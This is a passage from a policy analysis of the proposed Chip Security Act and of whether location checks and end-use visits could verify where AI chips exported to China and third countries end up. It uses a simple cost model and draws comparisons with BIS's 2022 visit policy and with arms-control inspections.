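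The choice of mechanism would determine whose consent BIS needs. A Chinese company that owns and runs its chips probably could not use the second option, because no American company controls the chips. An audit would need MOFCOM's permission, and Beijing would have to at least tolerate location checks. The bill's drafters seem to have anticipated some of this, since the regulations must explain how the requirement would work in countries with data localization or privacy laws.

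The bill is mainly about chips that reach China illegally. It does not explain how a mechanism should detect the transfer of a licensed chip between two users inside China. It would allow, but not require, the secretary to verify and record the ownership and location of any exported chip.

It also would not direct the secretary to require a kill switch, or any location mechanism that needs physical changes to the chip. So BIS might learn that a chip had stopped reporting its location, but the chip would still work for whoever had it.

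Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objected that "periodic" audits need not be random and that the main deadline had grown from 180 days to a year. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but both points are clear from the bill's text. The first is serious because advance notice was one of the main weaknesses of visits in China, though the regulations could still require surprise audits. The June version is also weaker than the committee's text, which required a rule that companies report chips whose location they could not confirm. The June version says only that the rule "may" include this. Without such reports, BIS might never learn about those chips.

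The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's own work on location verification supports Foster's claim that tracking is feasible in principle, but does not show how well it would work against owners who try to defeat it.

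The government's share of the work would be small. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more employees under the committee's version of the bill, at a cost of $12 million through 2031.

The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for adding it and other chip measures to the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, Faisal wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that congressional leaders had already agreed to include three such bills and that the full text could appear within days. That text may differ from Huizenga's June version.

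One of the other bills would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Chinese companies would then gain less from cooperating with location checks, though the chance to buy Blackwells later could become a reward for cooperating. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that China had already denounced the plan to add the measures to the defense bill in July.

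### Three owners and the threat of listing

Under the inequality for the 2022 policy, a government allows a check when it expects to lose more by refusing (*pV*) than by allowing it (*C* + *D*). For AI chips, the owner makes a similar calculation, and a check can fail if either the government or the owner refuses. The numbers below are again illustrative.

| Whose chips, and who decides | *p* | *V* | *pV* | *C* + *D* | Choice |
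|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed Chinese buyer: the company | 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 30 | Allow |
| Licensed Chinese buyer: its government | 0.9 | 30 | 27 | 30 | Refuse |
| Buyer already barred: the company | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 30 | Refuse |
| Data center in a third country: the company | 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 30 | Allow |
| Data center in a third country: a government that doubts the threat | 0.1 | 200 | 20 | 30 | Refuse |
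| Data center in a third country: a government that believes it | 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 30 | Allow |

Tencent is a licensed Chinese buyer that wants more chips. BIS approved far fewer H200s for it than Nvidia had asked to sell it, so Tencent could lose a great deal if it were put on the Unverified List. If it has kept its chips where it should, that threat gives it good reason to let them respond to location checks from a landmark server.

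It works less well on Beijing, which has itself been holding back H200 imports and may care less about losing them. So it matters whether a method needs a decision from MOFCOM or only from the buyer. A visit needs the ministry to act, whereas location checks can go ahead unless the government stops them. Companies also seem to have pressed the ministry successfully in 2022, and Tencent has more influence than a small maker of optical parts.

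The weak point is *p*, the probability that Washington would list a company. The US government earns money from H200 sales and wants to preserve its truce with China, so Beijing may doubt that Washington would list one of China's largest companies over some chips that don't respond to location checks.

A company on the Entity List with a presumption of denial has almost no legal supply of AI chips left to lose. It also never declared its chips, so BIS has nobody to ask for a visit or a reply. The United States could offer to remove the company from the list in exchange for access, but is unlikely to offer this to a military supplier.

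BIS has more leverage over whoever last declared the chips. Suppose a Malaysian reseller reports that 2,000 chips are in its data center and then sends them to a barred company in China. If the chips have to respond to a landmark near Kuala Lumpur, they will stop responding or respond too slowly. BIS may not learn where they went, but it will know which reseller to question, and that reseller still needs American chips. Dummy servers like those prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case would not help the reseller, because they can't produce the real chips' signatures.

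A data center operator in a third country such as Malaysia or Thailand may depend on American chips for its whole business, so it will usually agree to a check. Its government may have no particular reason to object, but if it does object, the operator can't let in a foreign officer on its own authority. BIS recognized this in its November 2026 rule by warning that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and other penalties.

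*V* is 200 in the last two rows because of the threat of import restrictions. At that value, the government gives in once it thinks the penalty is more than 15 percent likely. A smaller penalty with a fixed date, such as a pause in chip licenses for that country after 60 days of refused visits, might be more persuasive than import restrictions that BIS has only promised to consider.

### If Chinese-made chips are good enough

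The threat of losing American chips weakens as Chinese-made chips improve. Suppose Chinese chips can replace a share *s* of the value that a buyer would lose. The buyer then allows a check only if

*p*(1 − *s*)*V* > *C* + *D*

For the licensed buyer in the table, the two sides are equal when *s* is two-thirds. The buyer still cooperates below that value, but above it the buyer is better off refusing and using Chinese chips. A strict verification requirement also raises *C*, so the substitute becomes attractive at a lower *s*.

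By this measure, Chinese chips were probably not close substitutes for American ones in the first half of 2026, because companies applied to sell 3.4 million American AI chips to China. The Chinese government's reluctance to let them in suggests that it cares more than the companies do about building a domestic industry. It may accept weaker chips for some years to build one.

Substitutes could also undermine checks in third countries if China begins exporting AI chips in large numbers. The U.S. House amendment accounts for this possibility by requiring a yearly assessment of foreign competitors. The secretary could waive the security requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if other export control powers had failed to deal with the volume of foreign chips.

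A loss of leverage would matter less if Chinese chips were as good as American ones, because there would be little point in knowing where the American chips were. The difficulty comes earlier, when a company can manage with Chinese chips but American ones are still better for training the most advanced models or for military work.

### Two readings of the record

An optimistic reading is that governments can be persuaded to allow checks when refusing brings a prompt and credible penalty. BIS cleared 26 Chinese parties within ten weeks of setting its deadlines in October 2022. On this view, the main mistake before 2022 was letting refusals go unpunished, and AI chips need the same kind of deadline. BIS could apply it to chips that don't respond to location checks as well as to unanswered requests for visits.

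The other reading gives more weight to how limited BIS's access was. Even after the threat worked, officers could visit only a small share of the goods, on dates that MOFCOM had agreed to in advance. If BIS could get no more than that with 81 parties under threat, the United States should settle how it will verify chips before it allows their export.

rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes a BIS program that authorized data center operators only if they could verify that chips had stayed in the intended country, and that mentioned delay-based checks. The program was part of the worldwide licensing rule that BIS stopped enforcing in May 2025, so it offers little evidence of how this approach would work in practice.

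An exporter could also ship in stages. Suppose BIS approves 75,000 chips for a Chinese buyer in five batches of 15,000, and releases each batch only after the chips in the previous one have responded from the declared region for a month. At most 15,000 chips would be awaiting their first confirmation at any time. If the buyer stops cooperating, it loses the next batch immediately, without a vote by the committee that controls the Entity List. The arrangement is weakest after the fifth batch, when the buyer has all the chips and will keep cooperating only if it wants another license.

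Verification arranged before delivery still relies on the threat of lost trade, but the seller makes that threat when it has the most leverage, and withholding a shipment is easier than punishing a company later. Verification also still needs the owner's consent, because the owner can disconnect its chips at any time.

The main objection to making chip sales conditional on location checks is that Beijing may reject the terms. If it forbids companies to buy chips with these checks, the condition has the same effect as a ban, and Chinese chipmakers gain the customers. People who oppose the sales will not mind, but it would be a real setback for an administration that wants the revenue and wants Chinese companies to keep depending on American technology.

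For chips licensed for China, the second reading fits the evidence better. The 2022 policy shows that pressure can increase the number of visits, but the chips are easy to move and the terms of the visits leave plenty of time to move them. When an earlier law ordered checks without making sales depend on them, officers checked one of the 191 computers that had gone to China, as Congress learned in 1998. The first reading is more plausible in third countries, where many governments have less reason to obstruct an officer and a prompt penalty may be enough to secure a visit at short notice.

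### Where the comparison breaks down

AI chips are in some ways easier to verify than most of the goods that officers have checked in China. BIS has licensed them in a few very large orders, and one visit to a data center can cover thousands of chips. A chip can also produce a signature that proves its identity, which a machine tool or a bag of sensors can't do.

Other differences make it harder to check where chips are. Servers are easy to move, and the Super Micro case shows how much money there is in moving them. Chips also go out of date faster than most industrial machines. If a chip is at its most valuable for three or four years, a 100-day wait for a visit uses up a noticeable part of that time. But a buyer that needs new chips every few years has a reason to stay on good terms with the supplier.

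The biggest gap in the comparison concerns smuggled chips. Every end-use check starts with a declared buyer and a declared address, so the record of checks in China provides very little information about goods that never had either. Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem in the 1980s, when the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on facilities that states had declared and missed Iraq's secret weapons program. Avellar and Grunewald conclude from this that inspections should be one part of a wider system. For chips, that system would include intelligence, sales records and a register that shows when a chip is missing from where it should be.

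The record is also an uncertain guide to whether China would accept inspections under an international agreement on AI. The end-use visits ran in one direction. American officers looked at goods in China, and the main thing China received in return was continued trade. In arms control, states usually accept duties to each other. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, American inspectors visited Soviet sites and Soviet inspectors visited American ones. If *R* is the value a government places on being able to inspect the other side, the condition becomes

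*pV* + *R* > *C* + *D*

With a large enough *R*, a government could accept inspections even if it had no trade to lose. The United States and China may have some common ground. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that all nations have an interest in keeping AI chips away from terrorists and small rogue states, and proposes geolocation as one way to track the chips. That aim is narrower than limiting each other's AI programs, but each country would benefit from the other's cooperation.

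China's refusals may make it look less willing to accept inspections than it would be under a mutual agreement. The visits it did allow could overstate its willingness, because they may have left out the sites with the closest military ties. An agreement to limit advanced AI would require inspectors to reach the most sensitive data centers in both countries, and the United States has never had to open its own to Chinese officials.
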